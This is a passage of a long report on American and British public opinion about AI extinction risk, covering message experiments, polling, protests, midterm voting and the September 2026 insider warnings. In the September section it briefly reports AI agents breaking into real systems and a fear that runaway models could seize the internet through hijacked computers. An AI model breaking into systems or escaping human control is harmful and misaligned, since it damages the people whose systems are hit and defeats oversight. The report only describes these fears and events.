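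Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. The scores only compare the messages with one another, so one theme would have come last whether all 18 messages would have brought people out to protest or none had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure whether anyone signed a petition. They asked which messages people found compelling. AI Impacts also asked its participants what they found compelling, and they rated an argument about music highly.

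Job losses, the top-scoring theme, may be a weaker message than the score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who finds a message about job losses compelling might therefore respond by retraining rather than by taking political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues run campaigns, and they had argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages fail. They chose the wording of all 18 messages, so the extinction messages may have come last because they were unusually poorly written. But they take the danger of extinction seriously and had no obvious wish for that result. Their fieldwork came eleven months before Anthropic researchers began warning the public in September 2026, and before the Hugging Face incident gave campaigners a real case to cite.

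People may support restrictions on AI without being convinced that it threatens extinction. Engagious found that participants backed its six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation".

Three randomised experiments measured both how people saw a danger and what they would support or do about it:

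- Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, reports a master's dissertation at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans joined a control group or read one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI. One article was frightening, one stressed promising ways to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.
- In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, researchers told about half of 993 people that unrestricted use of AI tools could erode skill with numbers.
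- Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story about their own life after some policy had failed. An AI system drafted an opening from details they supplied and suggested phrases as they wrote. One experiment was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants read an expert's story instead.

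The table gives differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Treatment | How people saw the danger | What they would support or do |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna: frightening article | Largest rise in perceived risk | Largest rise in support for a six-month pause |
| Johanna: hopeful article | Smallest rise in perceived risk | Highest support for regulation, but not significantly above the other articles |
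| *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*: warning about skills | View of AI's effect on skills more negative by 0.43 SD | No change in demand for AI tools, more support for collective restrictions |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues: science funding, against an expert's story | Danger felt closer by 0.36 SD | Support for funding up 0.16 SD |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues: satellites, against an expert's story | Danger felt closer by 0.38 SD | Support for protection up 0.54 SD |

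Johanna's frightening article did more than the hopeful one to convince readers of the risk, increasing the share who called it extremely high from 2% to 9%. Support for regulation seemed to depend just as much on whether readers thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article did more to convince them that it would. The articles had little effect on whether people planned to read more about the subject or talk about it. Johanna wrote only one article in each tone, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also advises caution because the dissertation tested many things without firm hypotheses.

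The gap between belief and behaviour was widest in the experiment on skills. Participants had thought AI improved skill with numbers, and those who read the warning came to think the opposite. They wanted the tools as much as before, but they were more willing to restrict them for everyone. A parent who keeps a child off AI may fear that the child will fall behind classmates who use it, and a general rule removes that worry. Warnings about extinction could have the same effect, since nobody can lower the risk by giving up a chatbot. If so, researchers who look for changes in people's own use of AI, rather than in votes, petitions and support for laws, will miss much of a warning's effect.

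The personal stories made both dangers feel equally close but had very different effects on support for policy. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less than science funding does, though they also measured support differently in the two experiments. In the funding experiment, the story raised support by 0.32 SD among people who knew little about the subject and made almost no difference among the rest. Human extinction from AI used to resemble satellite security, because it was unfamiliar and the parties had no settled positions on it. Liberals and conservatives are now moving apart on it, so making the danger feel closer may do less to change what people want the government to do.

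## Why belief rarely turns into priority or action

Most American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not name it as a leading political issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reported that 27% called extinction by AI likely and 6% put AI among their two most important issues, while 25% called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

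That leaves about 2% of voters who expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. About 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The published figures are rounded, so there may be no difference at all. Expecting the end of humanity seems to have had almost no effect on what voters wanted politicians to work on, and some of those who chose AI were probably thinking about jobs.

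However, a question limited to two issues does not distinguish a voter who ranks AI third, behind prices and healthcare, from one who never thinks about it.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Psychologists have studied this gap for human extinction from any cause. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 2,147 people, four in the United States and one in China, run between July 2022 and March 2024. The researchers mentioned to participants causes including nuclear war, an asteroid, an engineered pandemic and advanced AI, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI.

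How much people seemed to care depended on how the researchers asked. In one study, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on this and guessed that it spends 2%. But when another 251 Americans had to choose between priorities by ranking eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about any other issue, and some put it near the top.

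Participants in the American and Chinese surveys also estimated the chance of extinction this century and said how high that chance would have to be before prevention became society's top priority.

| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Share whose required chance was above their own estimate | 71% | 64% |

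Most people seem to think extinction from AI is a real possibility but not likely enough to be a top priority. A quarter put the chance below 1%, while a minority gave figures high enough to raise the average American estimate to 20%.

### Expected value

The required figures are very high by the standard of expected value, a rule for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 100 lives on average, so it beats the certainty of saving one. A 5% chance of losing all eight billion people alive is equivalent to 400 million deaths. A programme that cut that chance by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. These totals leave out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

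Coleman and colleagues tested whether people's priorities would change if the scale of the loss was made more obvious. They recruited 1,000 Americans and asked half of them to imagine a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. These participants said how likely that would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then everyone answered the same question about the whole world's population. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for the world from 20% to 9.5%.

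The question about the city did not change what people wanted to spend money on. Participants rated how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction). The average was 0.54 without the question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

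Even the lower figure of 9.5% is far higher than expected-value reasoning implies. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so the required chance should be about 8,000 times lower. Someone who would prioritize the city only if its destruction were certain should prioritize the world at a chance of just 0.0125%.

Teaching people the rule made little difference in another experiment, with 568 Americans. Half took a 10- to 15-minute lesson on expected value. In one exercise, preparing for a volcanic eruption was worthwhile because the eruption, though unlikely, would kill thousands. Most people understood the lesson, and 85% got at least two of the three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to use the method for the remaining questions. The trained group's required chance of extinction was 20%, against 22% for the untrained group, and the two groups' priorities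 were almost identical.

The lesson had the opposite effect from the one the researchers had expected. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 12% in the untrained group and 5% in the trained group. After the lesson, more people thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority. Many of the untrained group's answers were probably rough guesses, and people became more careful with small probabilities after practising with them.

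Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, so that new reasoning hardly affects them. Their own data give some reason to doubt this, because context can apparently change people's priorities even when arithmetic does not. Participants in the city experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while those in the training experiment leaned towards current issues, with an average of about −0.7. That gap is about twelve times the effect of the question about the city, even though the researchers recruited both groups through the same website, two months apart. Just before the question about resources, all participants in the city experiment read about a risk that would kill the whole world's population, which may have made extinction seem more pressing.

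Giving the risk a low priority isn't necessarily a mistake, either. The expected value of an effort depends on how much it would lower the risk, so a 5% risk that nobody can reduce would deserve no money. Someone who dislikes gambling with public funds may also prefer a sure improvement in hospitals to a small chance of averting a catastrophe. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as a benchmark but acknowledge that other rules are reasonable.

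### Whether losing the future makes extinction worse

Much of the case for making extinction the top priority depends on the value of people who do not yet exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to disagree with his view that the last step, from nearly everyone to everyone, was the greater loss. He reasoned that survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would end humanity's future.

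*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that Derek Parfit was right that most people see a greater difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone than between that catastrophe and extinction. The study compared three outcomes, in which nobody, 80% of people or everyone dies. Judged by deaths alone, going from no deaths to 80% is four times as bad as going from 80% to 100%. The researchers asked participants which step was worse, and randomly gave some of them a different version of the question.

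| Version of the question | British participants who found the step to extinction worse | American participants who found the step to extinction worse |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a far better world | 77% | 67% |

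People seem to focus on the victims when they judge how bad extinction would be. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the question made the deaths less distressing or drew attention to the future, though the result for Americans asked about infertility could be due to chance. Participants who devote themselves to reducing existential risk consistently saw extinction as uniquely bad without these changes to the question. A campaigner and a member of the public could therefore agree that the chance of extinction is 5% and still disagree about how bad it would be.

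This helps explain why people list extinction alongside healthcare and poverty, while those who work on the risk think it belongs in a category of its own. It does not explain the whole gap, because 400 million expected deaths would be a reason to act even if nobody cared about future generations.

### Marches, votes and money

Few people have taken to the streets about AI, although the marches are growing.

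| Date | Place and organiser | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London, PauseAI | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at its peak, 500 over the day |
| March 2026 | San Francisco, led by Michael Trazzi | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | About 400, or over 200 |
| 21 November 2026 | London, Pause AI UK | Roughly 1,000, or "hundreds" |
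| 5 December 2026 | London, Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) put the crowd at San Francisco's July march at about 400, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices* put it at over 200. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000 people at the November march in London, or about one for every 9,000 Londoners.

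Not all the protesters were marching about extinction. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a February crowd whose worries ranged from safety to art and jobs. Protesters in November did name extinction, including a 33-year-old called Chris, who told a reporter that it sounded "very crazy and very science fiction", according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The organisers of the December march wrote about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage in Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, but did not mention extinction.

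SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay from October, argues that if most people truly believed AI would destroy humanity, there would be boycotts, enormous petitions and a bloc of single-issue voters. Its conclusion that "nothing happened" after that September's warnings was premature, since the largest march and the midterm elections came later. The essay also notes that people still use AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. That is weak evidence that the belief is insincere, because a chatbot can be useful now even if a later system is lethal.

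Voting is a better test, because it takes little effort and can change policy. After the American midterms in November 2026, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice, and AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In CBS News's exit poll (2026), voters asked to pick one top issue chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Yet *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. The figures are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue.

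On the same day, the side that opposed data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against the buildings and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Their reasons were mostly local. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports a pre-election survey that asked 1,000 American adults to explain their views of data centres in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common concern, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15% and higher bills at 10%. A further 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, so fear of extinction could plausibly account for at most 13% of the answers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks that wider anxiety about AI also affects how people see the buildings, so some of that anxiety may lie behind the other reasons.

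Political donations are an even weaker guide to public opinion, because they reflect what a small, rich group cares about. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent over $63 million on the midterms, and its rival Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, many of them in safe seats. Public First relied on money from Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety, and Leading the Future relied on the investor Marc Andreessen and other wealthy people in technology.

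Violence has been very rare. In spring 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail into the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and within days two other people shot at the door. Nobody was hurt. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) reports that the 20-year-old firebomber had joined a PauseAI online forum and written about existential risk, while the motives of the other two were less clear. It also reports that most prominent people in AI safety condemned the attacks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts that PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had condemned all violence in November 2025 after an alleged threat to OpenAI's offices.

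### Explaining the gap

People may never have believed the prediction. Someone who has not thought about extinction before can tell a pollster that it is "likely" and forget the question within the hour. In that case the answer was careless, and the person's ranking of priorities reflects what they really think. The fall in estimates after the lesson on expected value is some evidence for this. A pollster could check by asking the same people again a month later. If many of those who said "likely" now said "unlikely", the original 27% would be mostly noise. Some people may instead hide a real fear because, like Chris, they know how it sounds. They might reveal it in an anonymous questionnaire but not to an interviewer.

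Fatalists believe the prediction but think nothing can be done. Coleman and colleagues found little sign of them. In one study, 92% of participants said humanity could act to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, and in another, 67% agreed that society could reduce it meaningfully this century. But those answers were about extinction in general. A person might trust treaties to prevent a nuclear war and still think no government can stop the race to build more powerful AI. A survey that asked only about AI would show whether people are more fatalistic about it.

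Helplessness is a different attitude, in which people think the danger could be reduced but not by them. When Coleman and colleagues asked who could meaningfully reduce the risk, participants gave governments an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale and ordinary citizens only 3.0. At the December march, Pull the Plug spokesperson Ioan Marc Jones said that many people were scared and "don't know what to do about AI" (News, *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). People are also tempted to leave the work to others, because everyone benefits if humanity survives, whether or not they helped.

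If helplessness is the main obstacle, people should act once their vote can affect the outcome. The data-centre contests fit that prediction, but voters in them also stood to gain cleaner water and lower bills. A state referendum on capping the training of more powerful models would be a better test because it would offer no such local benefits.

Other people may have more urgent problems. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy in early October, and 73% about the price of food and other consumer goods, compared with half who were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. The high rankings for healthcare and poverty in the study by Coleman and colleagues fit the same pattern, since those problems already harm people, while extinction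 is a possible future harm.

Concern about energy prices has risen sharply, from 43% in January 2026, so this explanation can be tested. If worry about bills is lowering AI's ranking among people's priorities, that ranking should recover when prices fall. People with comfortable incomes should also rank AI higher than poorer people who think extinction equally likely. Comparing the two groups without matching their beliefs would be misleading, because better-off people tend to be more optimistic about AI.

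The gap may also be a sensible response to weak evidence. Experts disagree about extinction, nothing like it has happened, and even Hinton calls the published probabilities gut feelings. A voter might say "likely" for want of a better word and still want firmer evidence before demanding that the government spend billions. Pollsters at The Argument think the danger remains theoretical for most people until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then change very quickly. Jain compares it to abortion, where polls barely showed how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

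Believers argue that there will be no second chance. But a voter who expects smaller disasters to come first can reasonably wait for them before acting, even if they think the danger is fairly high.

An experimenter could compare several of these explanations by recruiting people who expect AI to cause human extinction but leave it out of their top issues, then randomly assigning them to read different things. Some would read about a credible plan for controlling AI, which should matter most to fatalists. Others would read about a coming referendum, which should matter to people who feel helpless, or a serious new AI accident, which should matter to those waiting for evidence. A control group would read something unrelated. Everyone would then rank the issues again. If none of the groups moved AI up the list, careless answers and more pressing needs would be the likelier explanations. Asking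 the same people again after a month would help to tell those two apart.

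## The September 2026 warnings and their effect on opinion

In September 2026 the public heard the extinction prediction from people who worked at the companies building AI or had just left them. No experiment had cleanly tested how such messengers affect opinion, and there was no control group in September. The evidence is therefore a sequence of events and a handful of polls, most of which asked different questions.

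### From the resignation to the President's "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic on 8 September after four months. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that he accused the companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself, and wrote that the people building it sincerely believed it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that his post was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators did not believe him.

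Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed Coxon, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade at over 10% and, according to Axios, said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

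By Wednesday afternoon members of Congress from both parties were responding. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who described "a blind race to build a death machine first", and the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who called the risks "dangerous and frightening" although he had been among the most vocal advocates of beating China in AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, so Coxon's post probably did not prompt it. Sanders then urged President Trump to agree on a pause with Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, who was due in Washington the following week.

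On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, arguing that companies were developing AI too fast to understand how it works. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian news report, reports that he fears a swarm of runaway models could take over the internet within six to twelve months through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported his call.

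On 14 September, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared together in Washington the next day to demand restrictions. On 19 September, Trump announced that he intended to set up an "Artificial Intelligence Force", but continued to back fast development.

### What the polls found

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, some before Trump's remark and some after it. In The Blaze's breakdown, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the widely reported 63%. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, leaving about 15% without an opinion.

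Journalists made the result sound stronger than it was. Interia summarised the 63% as people who see a serious threat, although the largest group among them had chosen "moderate". Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented an estimate of risk as an emotion. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction could reasonably call that a moderate risk without being terrified.

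Public First also polled over 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55% and 65% in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans.

YouGov polled 2,051 American adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, though Americans were hopeful about what AI could do for science. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

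The highest figure came from the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September, in which 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 25% were not. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or hostile governments. That is still a prediction of catastrophe, but Coxon was mainly warning about AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control.

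### Why the figures cannot go beside those of 2025

These results are hard to compare with older polls because the questions differ, so an apparent dramatic rise may not reflect a change in opinion. Fifty-three percent of Americans told Yahoo/YouGov in October 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, 63% told Public First in September 2026 that there was at least a moderate risk, and 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned. The first question is about likelihood, the second about degrees of risk and the third about worry. "Could potentially threaten" is also a much weaker phrase than "will destroy", and a person can be concerned about a threat without expecting it to end humanity.

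The polls show no rise in the share of people giving the strongest answer. In 2025, 20% of Yahoo/YouGov respondents thought the destruction of humanity very likely, and in 2026, 17% of Public First respondents thought it almost certain. This does not show a fall either, because "almost certain" is a stronger claim than "very likely".

The problem is even clearer in questions about a pause, where a careless comparison gives the opposite trend. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. After a week of warnings from insiders, 48% told Public First they wanted one. The warnings seem unlikely to have reduced support for a pause.

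| Poll | What respondents chose | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development of more advanced models | 48% |
| Public First, same question | Continue development | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | Slowing development would be a good thing | 55% |
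| Reuters/Ipsos, same question | Slowing development would be a bad thing | 13% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, same question | Slow down | 47% |
| Opinium, Britain, September 2026 | Pause the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger | 37% |
| Opinium, same poll | Stop developing them altogether | 18% |

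Public First asked respondents to weigh a pause against the large benefits that more powerful models might bring, and 22% said they did not know. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown, which appealed to many people who might have chosen a pause if the only alternative had been carrying on as before. The results are more consistent than they look from the percentages alone. Most people in these polls wanted companies to develop AI more slowly, and perhaps a third wanted a pause even when they could choose a slowdown.

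### Whether opinion moved

The better test is a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after 8 September. Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share who said yes rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest share so far, but only 1,277 people took part. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is around four points. Opinion may therefore not have moved at all, even though 69% said they had followed the calls for a slowdown.

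Quinnipiac's polls show the same pattern. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that this had risen to 55% by March 2026. In September it was 53%, so the public had mostly turned against AI before Coxon resigned. Polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, also shows a rise before September, from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

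Neither question mentions extinction, though. Someone who decided in September that AI could kill everyone might still find it useful for planning meals, and the daily-life question would miss that change. YouGov's extinction question is the closest match. Liberals' concern on it rose by 19 points between 2023 and September 2026, but with so long between the two polls, some of that rise may have come before the warnings. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats more concerned than excited about AI rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% by June 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Liberal Democrats' general worry had therefore risen about as much by June as liberals' worry about extinction had by September. The warnings may have added to the liberal shift that YouGov recorded,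 but much of it had probably already happened.

The September 2026 warnings can be compared with the most famous warnings of 2023. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and later that month he and hundreds of others signed the statement on extinction. When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, 43% were concerned. If the 2023 warnings raised concern, the effect had gone by then.

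Reports from Britain suggest that the warnings had a larger effect there, and that they changed behaviour. In late September the polling firm Opinium found that almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34 it was about a third. Most had cut down rather than stopped, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. If the poll is right, the warnings moved people to act in a way that earlier ones rarely had. But people are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and some may have given the answer that seemed responsible. Usage records from the AI companies would be much better evidence than a poll.

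### Whether it lasted

The October evidence is limited. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 8 October, a month after the resignation, on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call every aim important, so the question shows little about which they would choose.

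Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, was interviewed for the poll after a month of headlines about extinction. His main worry was that self-driving lorries would take his job. He mentioned *The Terminator* and said people relate to it, but he did not know where AI would end up and saw nothing he could do about it. His answer combines several of the attitudes that keep people who are concerned about AI from making it a priority.

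No pollster appears to have repeated an extinction question since the end of September. In the November elections, 1% of voters told Cygnal that AI had driven their choice, which is some evidence about the issue's priority and shows no sign of a lasting rise. Experiments on persuasion also suggest that most of a single message's effect disappears within a few months. But executives and politicians kept repeating the September warning and arguing over it, so those findings may not apply. YouGov could settle much of this by asking its question again and comparing the result with the 45% who were concerned in spring 2026.

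### Why this warning spread

Coxon was not the first insider to resign over safety. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four similar exits or joint statements since 2023, most by better-known people. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views on X. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post drew about a million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so not everyone counted read the post, but the gap is too large for this to change the comparison.

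Coxon's apparent sacrifice cannot be the main reason people responded so much more strongly to him than to Leike, Sharma or Hinton. People tend to believe a warning more readily when the speaker gives something up to make it, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world weeks before it planned to sell shares. But Leike and Sharma gave up jobs too, and Hinton left Google in order to speak. Coxon also had little authority, as a junior employee of four months.

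Hubinger's reply is a more likely cause of any change in opinion. He led a research team at the company Coxon had just accused, kept his job, and gave a probability and a timeframe. Readers could dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but former colleagues who publicly agreed with him were harder to dismiss. People could also repeat "10% within a decade" without knowing the technical argument. Axios repeated the figure and compared it with a warning from an aircraft maker's head of safety before take-off.

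The public was also angrier about AI than before. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were not a political issue when Hinton resigned and barely one when Leike did. Opinion on them shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, 64% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, 77% worried about higher electricity rates, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed having one nearby. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Sharma resigned as opinion was shifting, which only barely fits the theory.

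Anger about data centres may explain why people shared the post better than it explains why they believed it. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as separate sources of hostility to AI. The Public First results give that view some support, because at least 55% of people in each of the six countries saw a moderate or greater risk. If an American quarrel over electricity bills were the main reason people accepted the prediction, Americans should be much more worried than Germans and Spaniards.

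AI agents had also broken into real systems, most notably in the Hugging Face incident that summer. Lichtenberg recounts that in July over 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies responded with an open letter calling on Washington to back ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Some of Anthropic's founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist. The break-in made the danger less hypothetical, but most participants in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of it. It probably had more effect on the politicians and journalists who took up Coxon's post, and through them on everyone else.

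Luck may have played a large part in how much attention Coxon's resignation got. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads more of them to repeat it. Research on similar cascades finds that nearly arbitrary details, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour, often set them off. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The number of views is therefore no evidence of whether Coxon was right, and only weak evidence of whether the next resignation will get the same attention.

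### Fear as marketing

Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising for Anthropic's coming share sale. A company that says its product could become powerful enough to kill everyone is also saying that it will be extremely powerful. An industry-wide slowdown could also suit the leading companies, since none of them would lose ground to a rival. Kommersant observes that an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down could look like collusion and break American competition law.

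The suspicion that the warnings were meant to benefit AI companies fits some speakers better than others. It fits Coxon worst, because he had left the company that would have benefited and was accusing it. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but saying publicly that it has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to attract investors, who have to think about lawsuits and regulation. The suspicion fits the chief executives best, because they gain from being seen as both powerful and responsible, and they went on building the systems they warned about.

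Even for the AI company leaders, the evidence that the warnings were marketing is mixed. Amodei had issued similar warnings for years before the share sale, though those could also have been marketing. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026 because of safety concerns. If that was the real reason, the company was giving up an immediate advantage. Axios reported that the companies were "in full panic" over public hostility and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. A company seeking good publicity would not have chosen this result, but people often misjudge the effects of their own publicity, and investors may have found the warnings more appealing than the public did.

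In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought the leaders who gave the warnings were sincere, while 26% called the warnings marketing. This is surprising because Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are roughly right, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think they mean what they say about the danger. The two views are compatible, since someone can believe that Altman is frightened of superintelligence and also that he would build it anyway.

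## Elite and populist framings of authors who predict the future

People who hear a warning like those of September 2026 judge the speaker as well as the argument. They may see the speaker as an expert worth listening to or as a member of an elite with its own interests, and authors, reviewers and politicians encourage one view or the other.

Political scientists often follow Cas Mudde in defining populism as the belief that society is split between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should carry out the people's will. An extinction prediction doesn't fit this definition well because the elite would die too. Speakers who want a populist version usually say that AI companies are gambling at the public's expense, because the companies keep the profits if AI goes well and everyone bears the loss if it doesn't.

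Appeals to an elite, or against one, can lead people to accept the prediction or to reject it:

- Some accept it because experts and insiders do. Campaigners point to the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies on the 2023 statement.
- Some reject it as a preoccupation of the wealthy. The science writer Adam Becker takes this view in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about Silicon Valley's plans for the future.
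- Some accept it because they think an elite is gambling with ordinary people's lives. Senator Bernie Sanders argued in September 2026 that society should not let companies keep improving AI if their own leaders admit they are losing control of it.
- Some reject it as an elite's pretext for control. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some executives wanted regulation to shield them from competitors, and that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers".

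Andreessen is a billionaire, so an argument against an elite need not come from outside one.

### Bostrom's powerful readers

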